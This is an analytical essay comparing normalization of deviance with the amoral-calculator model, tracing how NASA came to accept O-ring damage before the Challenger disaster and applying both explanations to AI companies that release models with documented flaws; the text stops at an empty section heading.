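# Normalization of deviance and the amoral calculator as explanations of flawed AI releases

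## The Challenger disaster and the question it raises about AI releases

Normalization of deviance and the amoral calculator are two explanations of why an organization goes ahead with a technology after someone has warned it of a defect. In normalization of deviance, a group gradually redefines evidence of a problem as normal and acceptable, so that continuing seems correct to its members. An amoral calculator is a decision-maker who breaks a rule or causes harm whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization in a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which most people had until then blamed on calculating managers. AI companies now release models whose defects they have already described in writing, and either explanation could account for these releases.

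### The accident

*Challenger* lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. It carried seven people, including Christa McAuliffe, a New Hampshire teacher who planned to give lessons from orbit. NASA had already postponed the flight three times and had called off an attempt the day before, when trouble with a hatch handle delayed the countdown until the crosswinds were too strong. Overnight, ice built up on the launch tower. The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F (about 2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. President Reagan appointed the commission to investigate, and it is usually known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

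A shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of a large external tank that held liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the main engines. Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, sent each motor in segments to the launch site in Florida, where crews stacked them. Where two segments met, a lip on the upper one slid into a slot on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between the metal surfaces to keep burning gas inside the motor.

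At ignition, gas pressure pushes an O-ring into the gap and closes it, but the same pressure bends the joint and widens the gap within about six tenths of a second, so the seal has to work fast. A cold ring springs back from its compressed shape more slowly than a warm one and lags behind the moving metal. The Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F, and it estimated the temperature at the coldest point of the failed joint at 28°F, give or take five degrees. It attributed the failure to a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the segments, the effects of reusing them and the strain of launch.

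On the evening of 27 January, in a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol's managers at first supported that advice, then reversed it late in the evening. The Rogers Commission later established that nobody had told the crew of any concern about how low temperatures might affect the shuttle.

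Launch film showed a puff of grey smoke coming from a joint near the bottom of the right booster less than a second after ignition. Eight darker puffs followed within two seconds, and their colour suggested that grease, insulation and rubber in the joint were burning. Then the smoke stopped. The Commission left open whether combustion debris had plugged the leak for a while or the leak had continued out of the cameras' view. At about 59 seconds a small flame appeared in the same area, and within six seconds it had breached the external tank. At 72 seconds the lower strut between the booster and the tank came away, the booster swung round, and the hydrogen tank failed. Burning hydrogen enveloped the shuttle, and aerodynamic forces broke the orbiter apart 73 seconds after liftoff, at 46,000 feet. All seven crew members died. No alarm had sounded in the cockpit, but one would not have saved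 them, because the crew had no survivable way to abort while the boosters were firing.

### From misconduct to mistake

The public inquiry revealed that managers had launched after engineers objected, and that O-rings had been coming back damaged from shuttle flights for years. These facts seemed to settle the question of blame. The Commission traced the problem to a faulty joint design. NASA and Thiokol at first did not see its danger, later did not fix it, and finally flew with it as "an acceptable flight risk."

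Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the explanation most people then accepted. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so the program depended on fees from commercial satellite companies, and more flights a year meant more paying cargo. Under this pressure, managers disregarded the engineers' advice and knowingly broke rules requiring them to pass safety concerns up the hierarchy. On this account, the managers were amoral calculators who understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule.

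The Rogers Commission called the launch decision flawed, but it also found that the senior officials who approved the launch knew neither the recent history of O-ring problems nor the continuing opposition of Thiokol's engineers. It thought they would very probably not have launched had they known all the facts. These officials could not have weighed a danger they had not heard of, so the charge of amoral calculation falls on managers lower down, at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. The Commission came close to making that charge against Thiokol's managers when it concluded that they had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

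Vaughan at first believed the amoral calculator explanation. She had written on corporate crime, arguing in 1983 that competition and scarcity pressure organizations to break rules, that their structure gives them the opportunity, and that regulators fail to deter them. When *Challenger* was lost, she was looking for a case of misconduct by a complex organization not run for profit, and NASA seemed ideal. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the Commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to ..."

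Vaughan's definition of misconduct required a broken rule, so she compared the three most controversial violations alleged by the Commission with NASA's own written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the managers had followed the procedures (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) places the discovery in a cottage in the Oxfordshire village of Bladon, where Vaughan was ill during a research year at Oxford. She dropped her hypothesis of misconduct and started over, and what she had imagined as a chapter in another book became *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a volume of more than 500 pages.

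She concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake rather than misconduct. She thought schedule pressure at NASA had played a critical role, but she denied that the managers had recognized a grave danger and accepted it for the sake of the schedule. In her account, engineers and managers had together come to see O-ring damage as normal, and they believed it was safe to fly.

Obedience to rules cannot establish this by itself, since a manager can gamble while following them. The rest of Vaughan's case depends on what people at NASA believed at the time, and she had unusually good material on that. The Commission had asked NASA for every document about the boosters since the beginning of the shuttle program, and it later deposited the collection in the National Archives in Washington. In 1998 Vaughan described more than 200,000 original NASA and contractor documents, including over 9,000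 pages of deposition transcripts. In 2004 she gave a different count, of over 122,000 pages of catalogued NASA documents. Either figure is far more than researchers usually get to see of an organization under suspicion.

The transcripts came from 160 interviews that government investigators had conducted for the Commission. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified before it. Vaughan also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for all shuttle launches. The Commission had worked through the same archive under a three-month deadline, and its members had searched it by name and keyword, so they could read a memo without seeing the decisions that came before and after it. Vaughan had years to work, and she read the record in chronological order, from 1977 to the launch.

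She also conducted her own interviews, but left the most important ones until late. She told Davies that hindsight would distort what people said after so public an event, so she wanted to work out what had happened from documents of the period before she asked anyone about it. She did not interview the five key NASA managers until 1992, and the first conversations lasted four to eight hours.

Documents written before the accident have a great advantage over testimony because their writers did not know that it would happen. But they are incomplete, since an engineer may keep a doubt out of an official chart and a manager has little reason to write down an unflattering motive. Vaughan warns that anyone who works from archives must consider what went unrecorded.

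### How an AI model reaches the public

To build an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot, a developer uses computers to adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it will do. Staff, and often outside specialists, give it standard sets of questions, try to provoke dangerous or dishonest answers, and count the failures. The result is usually a rate, such as the number of harmful answers per thousand attempts.

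Someone then has to decide whether that rate is low enough. The company can delay, retrain the model, add a filter that blocks certain answers, restrict access to a few customers, or go ahead with the release. Release here means making an AI model or feature available to users outside the company that built it. For a major model, the developer commonly publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and known flaws. After release, the developer watches for complaints and misuse, and can rewrite the model's standing instructions, tighten a filter, train a corrected version or withdraw the model.

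A known flaw is a defect that the developer had documented or been warned about before the release. Suppose testers ask a chatbot for legal precedents and find that it sometimes invents a court ruling. They record how often this happens, and the company releases the chatbot anyway. The invented rulings are then a known flaw. If nobody had noticed them until a lawyer cited one in court, they would not be a known flaw, and the question would instead be whether the testing was good enough.

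Testing was similarly limited for shuttle engineers. Vaughan told Davies that no test could reproduce all the forces that would act on the shuttle in flight, so the engineers learned by doing. AI developers cannot reproduce in testing everything that millions of users will ask, and they too learn a good deal from use. Unlike NASA, they can alter a model while people are using it, which makes it easier to defend releasing first and repairing later. But NASA recovered its boosters after a flight and could inspect the O-rings for damage, whereas a developer may never learn of a false answer that misleads one person in a private conversation.

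*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends the comparison with *Challenger* by arguing that the conditions for normalization are already visible in AI companies: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, organizational structures that hide problems, and weakening independent oversight. It adds that opaque systems make warning signals harder to read, and that immature regulation leaves developers to write their own safety norms. These conditions are a reason to take normalization seriously, but they do not show that it has occurred in any particular release. Commercial pressure and weak oversight are also consistent with managers knowingly risking harm.

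Why would a developer release a model with a known flaw? Its managers may have weighed the harm to users against the gain from releasing and preferred the gain. They may have seen the flaw so often, with so little consequence, that they no longer treat it as a warning. Or they may have done something else, for example stated the danger publicly, given their reasons and proceeded. A system card that describes the flaw does not show which of these happened, because it proves only that somebody noticed the flaw. NASA's engineers had also recorded the O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster.

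The answer affects the remedy. A larger fine may deter a manager who weighs harm against gain, but one who sincerely believes the product is safe does not expect to be fined. In that case, a remedy has to change how the company interprets its own warnings, or give the decision to someone who does not share the manager's belief.

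## The amoral-calculator model: harm as a weighed choice

### Three images of the firm that breaks a rule

The phrase "amoral calculator" comes from a 1984 essay by the American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz. After interviewing business managers and the officials who regulated them, they described three images of a firm that breaks rules: the amoral calculator, the political citizen and the incompetent organization.

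Suppose a rule requires AI companies to test every new model for thirty days, and one company releases a model after ten. If its managers are amoral calculators, they have worked out that twenty extra days of sales are worth more than the likely fine. If the company is a political citizen, its managers usually obey the law but think this rule is unreasonable, perhaps because the new model barely differs from one they have already tested. If the company is incompetent, the people who scheduled the release had never heard of the rule, had misread it, or thought another department was handling it.

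Corneliussen (2004), in *Justifying Non-Compliance*, reviews the research on each image. The managers who spoke to Kagan and Scholz complained of conflicting regulations, poorly trained inspectors and unreasonable paperwork, and resented inspectors who treated them like criminals. On incompetence, she cites Christopher Stone's 1975 study of corporate scandals. In many of Stone's cases, managers did not know that their subordinates were taking short cuts. In others, the production department understood the law differently from the company's lawyers, or safety testers lacked the authority to make anyone attend to their concerns.

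The right style of enforcement depends on why an organization broke the rule. A regulator tries to deter a calculator by making penalties likely and heavy enough to outweigh the gain. It negotiates with a political citizen by listening to the objection, explaining the rule and sometimes adapting it. It educates an incompetent organization. Kagan and Scholz warned that a regulator that assumes the wrong cause can make matters worse. A confused firm does not learn how to comply from a fine, and a manager with an honest objection may become an opponent after being fined. A calculator can listen to advice and keep breaking the rule.

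Real firms do not always fit one type. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, see some merit in matching enforcement to a firm's reasons for breaking a rule, but they note that later research has questioned how distinct Kagan and Scholz's types are. Corneliussen's own case illustrates the difficulty. A Norwegian biotech firm grew genetically modified bacteria in large quantities and had to inactivate them before discharging its waste. When the authorities asked for test results, the firm disclosed that at least 8 of that year's 142 discharges had contained incompletely inactivated organisms. In another 5, genes for antibiotic resistance had not broken up properly.

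The firm's licence required it to report accidents, and it had not reported these. It said it had been unsure when it had to report. It had also never analysed how well its waste treatment worked, because it and the health ministry had agreed at the start that the method was the best available. One could call this ignorance of the rule, a sincere belief that the firm was doing enough, or a silence that suited the firm. Corneliussen concluded that the firm's behaviour did not fit any single category.

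### The calculator's rule

The amoral calculator is the simplest of the three images to write down. The calculator goes ahead if

G > p × d × F

Here G is the gain from going ahead instead of taking the next-best option, such as delaying a release to repair a flaw. F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the firm will have to pay it. The discount d, between 0 and 1, accounts for the time before the penalty is due, since a payment due in several years burdens the firm less than the same payment today. The product of the three terms on the right is the expected penalty.

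The reasoning is much older than Kagan and Scholz. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz, 1997) recounts the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's argument that the pain of getting caught must cancel out the pleasures and profits of breaking the law. Gary Becker and other economists later restated this argument in modern economic terms.

An imaginary AI developer would earn $200 million more by releasing a flawed model now than by repairing it first. Its lawyers think there is a 50% chance that someone will trace the resulting harm to the flaw, a 40% chance that a regulator will then bring a case, and a 50% chance that the regulator will win. Multiplying these gives p = 0.1. The case would take between four and five years. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar paid then is worth about 80 cents now, so d = 0.8.

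With a penalty of $1 billion, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $80 million. That is below the $200 million gain, so the calculator releases the model. The expected penalty equals the gain when F is $200 million divided by 0.08, or $2.5 billion. Only a penalty above that amount, which is 12.5 times the gain, deters the release.

A low value of p is realistic for many kinds of corporate harm. In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* (1982), Braithwaite and Geis pointed out that a murder usually leaves a body, whereas people may never learn that an employer's safety violations caused a miner's fatal lung disease. Even when an authority suspects a company, it may fail to prove guilt, because the company can hire excellent lawyers and scientific evidence rarely proves the cause of an injury beyond reasonable doubt.

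### Foresight and indifference

The calculator is amoral because the inequality has no term for the harm itself. If the flaw in the imaginary model would cost users $500 million, that loss affects the decision only to the extent that it changes G, p or F, for example because customers leave or a court awards damages.

The model therefore assumes that a manager foresees the harm and cares about it only as a cost to the firm. Either can be true without the other. A manager may calculate without being amoral if she foresees that an AI system will injure some users, cares about them, and still releases it because she believes it will help many more. Another manager may care only about revenue and have no idea that the product is dangerous. Vaughan similarly argues that a calculation of costs and benefits becomes amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taint it, so that intentional wrongdoing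 or harm results.

Foresight is easier to establish than indifference, because warnings and test results leave a written record. But a warning does not prove that its reader believed it. Indifference leaves fewer traces, and outsiders often infer it from the act. Vaughan explains that because a rule forbids the conduct and carries a penalty, anyone who breaks it appears to have acted with intent, weighed the costs and benefits, and had some forethought of the harm. A broken rule is not enough to prove this, though it may be true in a given case.

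### Evidence that managers calculate

The classic evidence comes from a conspiracy among American makers of heavy electrical equipment. Over seven years they fixed prices and rigged bids on some $7 billion of sales, according to Time's *Corporations*, which covered the sentencing in Philadelphia in February 1961. The defendants included vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies according to Geis's *White Collar Crime*. Geis, a criminologist, gave the first detailed view of what executives thought about their own violations in his 1967 study of the case. He quoted executives who had known, while they were colluding, that price-fixing was illegal and harmed society.

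The judge fined the 29 companies a total of $1,787,000, Time reported, or about 26 cents for every $1,000 of sales. If the conspiracy raised prices by only 1%, it brought in an extra $70 million, about 39 times the fines. On those figures, an amoral calculator would have joined even if certain of being caught, although the comparison leaves out any damages that customers could recover in court.

It also leaves out prison, though executives in antitrust cases had rarely gone there. In October 1959, while the electrical investigation was under way, a court jailed four Ohio businessmen for antitrust violations. The news frightened the electrical executives, and some agreed to testify against their colleagues in return for immunity, according to Time. They could evidently weigh a penalty once it threatened them personally, but this does not show whether they had weighed one years earlier, when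 they first agreed on prices.

Vaughan reads Geis's evidence differently from most scholars. She points out that he found the executives conforming to the norms of their industry. They knew they were breaking the law but did not see their conduct as deviant, much as most drivers who go slightly over the speed limit know it is illegal and do not think of themselves as wrongdoers.

If Vaughan is right, the executives may never have weighed the profit against the risk, because price fixing was the norm in their industry. But by her own summary of Geis, they also knew that their conduct was harmful. Price fixing can also become the norm in an industry because it is profitable. The case is therefore strong evidence that respectable executives will knowingly do harm, but weaker evidence that they decide to do so by calculation.

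The other famous example is an internal Ford memo that compared the cost of fixing a dangerous defect in the Pinto with the cost of the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each. Its meaning is disputed. Frank Cullen, who wrote the leading study of the case, told Vaughan that Ford's managers may have seen the decision as "simply good business."

Several researchers who interviewed managers in the 1980s also found support for the amoral-calculator model. Vaughan considers all this evidence suggestive but far from definitive. None of the researchers had designed their projects to study how people decide, and all had to rely on what people said afterwards.

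### Evidence that they usually do not

Kagan and Scholz argued that most firms, most of the time, do not behave as amoral calculators. In a 1982 book, which Corneliussen quotes, Kagan and Eugene Bardach had suggested that "bad apples" make up about 20% of the firms under an average regulatory program, and added that even this was almost certainly too high. The figure was a rough guess rather than a measurement, though it agreed with what commentators said and with how regulators worked.

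Peter Grabosky came closer to a direct test in 1989, with 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies in Australia, ranging from excessive force by police and prison officers to gross waste of public money. Vaughan reports that he found evidence in only 2 of the 17 that those involved had carefully weighed the benefits and drawbacks. That is striking for a model so many people take for granted, but the result needs some caution. Grabosky chose his cases to illustrate different kinds of illegality, not at random. Public agencies do not earn profits, so their staff may have less to calculate than a company's managers. Officials who did weigh the consequences of breaking the law also had good reason not to write it down.

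In work published in 1987 on how managers think about risk in general, James March and Zur Shapira found that managers rarely assess risk by systematically multiplying every possible outcome by its probability. Managers find it hard to put numbers on costs and benefits, rely on a few key values, and pay particular attention to how bad the worst result could be. They therefore take fewer risks when the stakes are higher.

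This is a problem for the inequality, under which a certain fine of $100 million and a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion fine deter equally if both fall due at the same time. A manager who thinks mainly about the size of the possible loss will fear the second much more. Such a manager still responds to penalties, but an analyst who relied on expected values alone would misjudge how strongly.

Scholz came to a similar view of his earlier work. When he began studying enforcement in the 1970s, he believed simple deterrence models could explain most of what mattered. These models assume fully informed companies, clear laws, managers who comply mainly to avoid legal punishment, and agencies that detect and punish violations as well as their resources allow. After two decades of research, he thought these assumptions captured "a very small, albeit important, part of a much larger picture."

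Scholz doubts the first assumption mainly because managers have limited attention. Busy managers deal with the most immediate trouble and choose familiar solutions that seem good enough. Meanwhile, a risk elsewhere can grow to a level they would want to avoid if they knew about it. Scholz thinks this is most likely when the warning signs are infrequent and hard to interpret. He adds that companies generally discover an innovation's commercial potential long before anyone knows what harm it may do. Even a greedy manager in that position lacks the foresight an amoral calculator would need.

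Defenders of the model can reply that managers need not do any arithmetic, as long as they behave as if they had. This defence is reasonable for predicting how a whole industry will respond to a new penalty. Vaughan notes that sociologists who use rational-choice theory mostly work at this level and do not try to explain what one person will do in a particular situation. But the charge against NASA's managers was about what they knew and what they were willing to sacrifice, and a model that only predicts behaviour cannot support it. Nor can such a model support the accusation that an AI company's managers knowingly traded their users' safety for revenue.

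Vaughan had no doubt that social settings can produce amoral calculators, but she complained in 1998 that scholars and regulators often assumed amoral calculation and seldom tested for it.

### Why the model is so often assumed

Part of the reason is that the story is familiar. Scholz compares it to a Western in which greedy men in black hats prey on innocent citizens until a sheriff in a white hat makes them behave. Ethical Systems' *Cultivating Conscience* traces the legal version to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. From the 1960s, economists applied much the same assumption to households, firms and politics.

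The amoral-calculator model remains common in writing about technology companies. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that these firms have an incentive to treat enforcement as a manageable cost of doing business, and can pay for expensive audits while ignoring the causes of the harm. It proposes "direct deterrence" aimed at the design of products and the individuals who profit from them. Academic criminologists use a wider range of explanations. In *The Criminology of Regulation*, Simpson and van Rooij (2026) describe continuing research on rational choice in corporate crime, and count the normalization of deviance among the interests that criminologists share with scholars of regulation.

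Researchers who compare companies have repeatedly found that violations are associated with competition and financial strain. This correlation has also made the amoral-calculator model more credible, since it is what we would expect if managers under pressure weighed the risks and decided to break the law. Vaughan objects that such studies contain no information about how anyone decided. The same correlation would appear if pressure made people cut corners without noticing the danger.

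It is hard to find out how a company made its decisions, partly because a company under suspicion is reluctant to let a sociologist read its files. Corneliussen was able to study the Norwegian biotech firm in detail because an official at the health ministry gave her the file, except for a few confidential papers, and let her photocopy it. Interviews can be unreliable because, as Braithwaite and Geis observe, everyone in a large organization can give a different account of company policy and blame someone else.

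Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with surveys. They describe an imaginary violation to managers, vary the likely punishment, and ask whether the managers would go ahead. Vaughan thinks this design assumes what it should be testing. The researchers tell the managers that the act is a violation and spell out its costs and benefits, which seldom happens at work. Managers who answer the question therefore have to weigh those costs and benefits, whereas in an actual company they might never have recognized that there was anything to weigh.

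## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage, 1977 to 1985

Vaughan examined how people at NASA decided whether there was a danger at all, whereas the amoral-calculator model starts with managers who already see a danger and decide whether to accept it. She found the same cycle throughout the history of the booster joints. When something unexpected happened to a joint, the engineers at first treated it as an increased risk. They analysed it, found a cause peculiar to that joint or flight, calculated that the seal could tolerate the damage with a margin, and recommended accepting the risk and flying. When another flight came back damaged, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted.

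These judgements came from the work group, the engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall who assessed the boosters. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, uses "normalized" for what the group concluded in official decisions, so an engineer could help normalize a problem and still worry about it.

### A joint that opened, 1977 to 1980

Thiokol based the shuttle's booster on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. A Titan joint had a single O-ring, shielded by tightly fitting insulation. Thiokol instead filled the space between the booster's segments with asbestos putty, and added a second O-ring in case the primary one failed. Its engineers expected ignition pressure to close the joint, and neither they nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

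In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint bent open by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm) at the primary ring. Engineers called this joint rotation. If the gap grew too wide, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal and no longer serve as a backup.

Thiokol's engineers doubted that rotation would cause much trouble and scheduled no tests to check. At Marshall, engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He also wrote two memos warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and his branch chief signed them in January 1978 and January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them. When Ray took the test data to an O-ring manufacturer, its staff suggested considering a different type of seal.

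NASA kept the joint but tightened the fit with larger O-rings and thicker shims, and in 1980 its specialists judged the safety factors adequate. That November, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the entry for that classification, NASA conceded that once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

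Ray's memos show that at least one person at NASA saw the danger clearly before the shuttle had flown. The memos are compatible with Vaughan's account only if Ray's colleagues honestly found the opposing calculations more convincing. That is plausible, because Thiokol and Marshall could not agree on how far the joint opened. They eventually arranged a referee test, which was still unfinished when *Challenger* flew.

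### The first damage, 1981 to 1983

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The O-ring sealed a field joint, the kind of joint that crews assembled at the launch site and that later failed on *Challenger*. No field joint on a recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion.

Thiokol's engineers suspected that gas rushing through small holes in the putty formed jets, each burning the O-ring at one spot. They began testing different ways of applying the putty while the shuttle kept flying.

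Vaughan considers this first acceptance the critical decision. The design had allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as intended. Once the group had accepted some, they began asking how much a ring could stand. One manager told her it was "like you've lost your virginity. You can't go back." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle and had Vaughan on its staff, also called the first acceptance a turning point.

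The evidence for 1981 is thinner than for later years, however. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, and according to the Rogers Commission nobody discussed it at the reviews before the third flight. People may have accepted the damage after careful thought, or they may have hardly noticed it.

In 1982, new tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. That December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, which meant that it officially no longer had a dependable backup and that failure of the primary ring alone could kill the crew. Program rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983.

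The new classification did little to change the belief that the joint had a working backup seal. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center, told the Commission he had expected both seals to work except when an unlucky combination of dimensions left the joint too loose. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one seal said he had thought the joint had two. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who approved the waiver, remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program." These men were defending themselves after a disaster, but their account is consistent with the briefings of 1984 and 1985, in which engineers still counted on the secondary ring.

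### A margin of five thousandths of an inch, 1984

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion of about 0.04 inches in a field joint and in a joint connecting a motor to its nozzle. Thiokol filed a problem report, and this time the work group went through the whole cycle in writing.

The engineers reasoned that a jet of gas could burn a ring only until the gas had filled the small space between the putty and the ring, because the flow would then stop. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches in that time. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. The worst damage the engineers thought possible was therefore only 0.005 inches less than the damage a ring had survived. After further tests, they raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches.

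Some engineers objected. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and called its plans for solving the problem "very weak." George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, thought the joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. But on 8 March the people reviewing the next flight began to speak of "acceptable" erosion, and at the end of the month NASA headquarters agreed to fly even though more erosion was possible.

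The group also found that one of its own safety checks was a cause of the erosion. Before each flight, crews pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. Putty could hold back the air and hide a faulty primary ring, so NASA had raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, enough to blow through the putty. The air left holes that hot gas could enter at ignition. In the first nine flights, inspectors had found damage in only one field joint. After the change to 200 pounds, they found problems in field joints on 6 of the next 15 flights. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up.

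Thiokol and NASA knew that the higher pressure made erosion more likely. They accepted the erosion, which they thought harmless, in return for greater confidence that each ring was in place. If they were right about the margin, the trade was reasonable. But erosion had been a sign that the joint was not working as designed, and now the engineers could regard it as a side effect of making the joint safer.

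In April 1984 headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints. Thiokol produced a plan the following month but did not deliver its final answer until August 1985, after eight more flights.

### Cold weather and a failed seal, 1985

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off after three very cold nights, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas eroded the primary rings in two field joints, by 0.010 and 0.038 inches. Both burns were shallower than the one in 1981, but gas had also got past both primary rings before they sealed. In one joint it blackened the grease behind the primary ring across nearly a third of the joint's circumference, and heat reached the secondary ring. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly thought this far more serious than damage to a ring that had already sealed. He described a race between the gas eroding the ring and the ring closing the gap.

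Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, sent an urgent request for a history of all the erosion. In February, Thiokol named cold as a factor for the first time. Its engineers said that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past a ring, but they also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. They warned that the next flight might behave the same way and concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable."

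Vaughan regards the cold as a weak signal at the time, because nobody expected such a run of cold nights to recur. She quotes Boisjoly's remark that there was "no scramble to get temperature data." Yet that spring Thiokol tested how O-rings behaved in the cold. Its engineers squeezed rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at about the rate a joint opened. At 100°F the rings stayed in contact. At 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F they had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

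These results are hard to describe as a weak signal, because a joint opened in less than a second. The engineers had been studying how well the secondary ring could back up the primary, and may not have seen the results as a reason to limit launch temperature. Thiokol sent the results to Marshall in August, but did not mention temperature when it briefed Marshall on erosion in September.

A worse surprise had come in June, when technicians in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from the flight of 29 April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, well over half its thickness, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it by 0.032 inches. The maximum erosion of a primary ring was supposed to be 0.090 inches, or only 0.070 according to a newer model.

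Once again the engineers found an explanation specific to the joint. Crews had checked it at 100 pounds per square inch, and because the putty could withstand that pressure, they could have missed a faulty ring. The calculated maximum erosion applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not. The remedy was to check every nozzle joint at 200 pounds. On 2 July, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed and, for the first time, offered a justification for erosion of a secondary ring.

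Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Rogers Commission, asked Mulloy why the failure had not made him doubt the calculations for the field joints too. He replied that crews were already checking those joints at 200 pounds. The answer was coherent, but it meant that a ring could lose almost twice the supposed maximum and engineers could still keep the calculation by treating that ring as a case it had never covered.

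By now several engineers were frightened. Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president for engineering on 31 July that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He later testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, and that he had said so, but "not to the right people." Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA had started work on the problem but was not rushing.

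The engineers' fear counts against the idea that everybody sincerely believed the boosters were safe. Vaughan answers that the same engineers, including those who later opposed the *Challenger* launch, continued to recommend flying in official reviews. This fits her definition of normalization, but it also means that official approvals don't reliably show what each engineer believed in 1985.

Over these years the language of the reviews changed too. The Rogers Commission compared the damage on each flight with what NASA headquarters heard about it before a later launch:

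| Date of flight | Deepest erosion of a primary O-ring | What the headquarters review heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 in | Nothing |
| February 1984 | 0.040 in | Some erosion was possible and acceptable |
| August 1984 | 0.046 in | The erosion was "allowable" |
| January 1985 | 0.038 in, with gas past the ring | An "acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 | 0.171 in, with erosion of the secondary ring | The problem was "closed" |
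| August 1985 | 0.064 in | "Within experience base" |
| October 1985 | 0.075 in | Within "previously accepted experience" |
| November 1985 | 0.039 in, with gas past a ring in the other booster's nozzle joint | There had been no anomalies |

NASA kept loosening its standard for judging O-ring damage, though the damage did not get steadily deeper. In 1981 any erosion was a departure from the design. By the end of 1985, a flight could return with burned rings in both nozzle joints and Mulloy's team would report no anomalies, because earlier flights had come back with worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

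### Why the damage did not look like a trend

Vaughan attributes this history to the belief the work group built up through its own decisions, a wider culture that kept that belief in place, and an organizational structure that prevented outsiders from correcting it.

The work group expected the shuttle to have problems, because it was a new design, it was built to fly repeatedly, and every flight returned with something to repair. In 1981 NASA set out an "Acceptable Risk Process" that required engineers to analyse whatever danger remained after they had done all they could, and to decide before each flight whether it was tolerable. "Acceptable risk" was therefore a formal label that people at NASA used every day, though an outsider who saw it in a memo about burned seals might well have thought the writer reckless.

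The damage was also irregular. Vaughan calls the signals mixed when several good flights followed a damaged one, which seemed to confirm that the engineers had solved the problem. In late 1984, for example, two flights in a row came back with no O-ring damage. A weak signal was hard to interpret, or came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, like the cold of January 1985. A signal became routine when it appeared so often that people took it as proof that they understood the joint.

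Vaughan argues that steady damage from a single cause might have shaken the engineers' confidence, but they dealt with one incident at a time, and each had its own explanation. Her claim that most flights had no booster anomalies holds only for the early years. In the Rogers Commission's table of O-ring problems, 12 of the 15 flights from February 1984 to early January 1986 had erosion, escaping gas or heat damage in a field or nozzle joint. Since damage was no longer rare by 1985, Vaughan's explanation has to rest mainly on its having become routine.

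The field joints give her argument more support. They had problems on only 6 of those 15 flights, and on none between January and October 1985. Someone worried mainly about field joints could have thought for most of that year that things had improved.

### Pressure that comes before a choice

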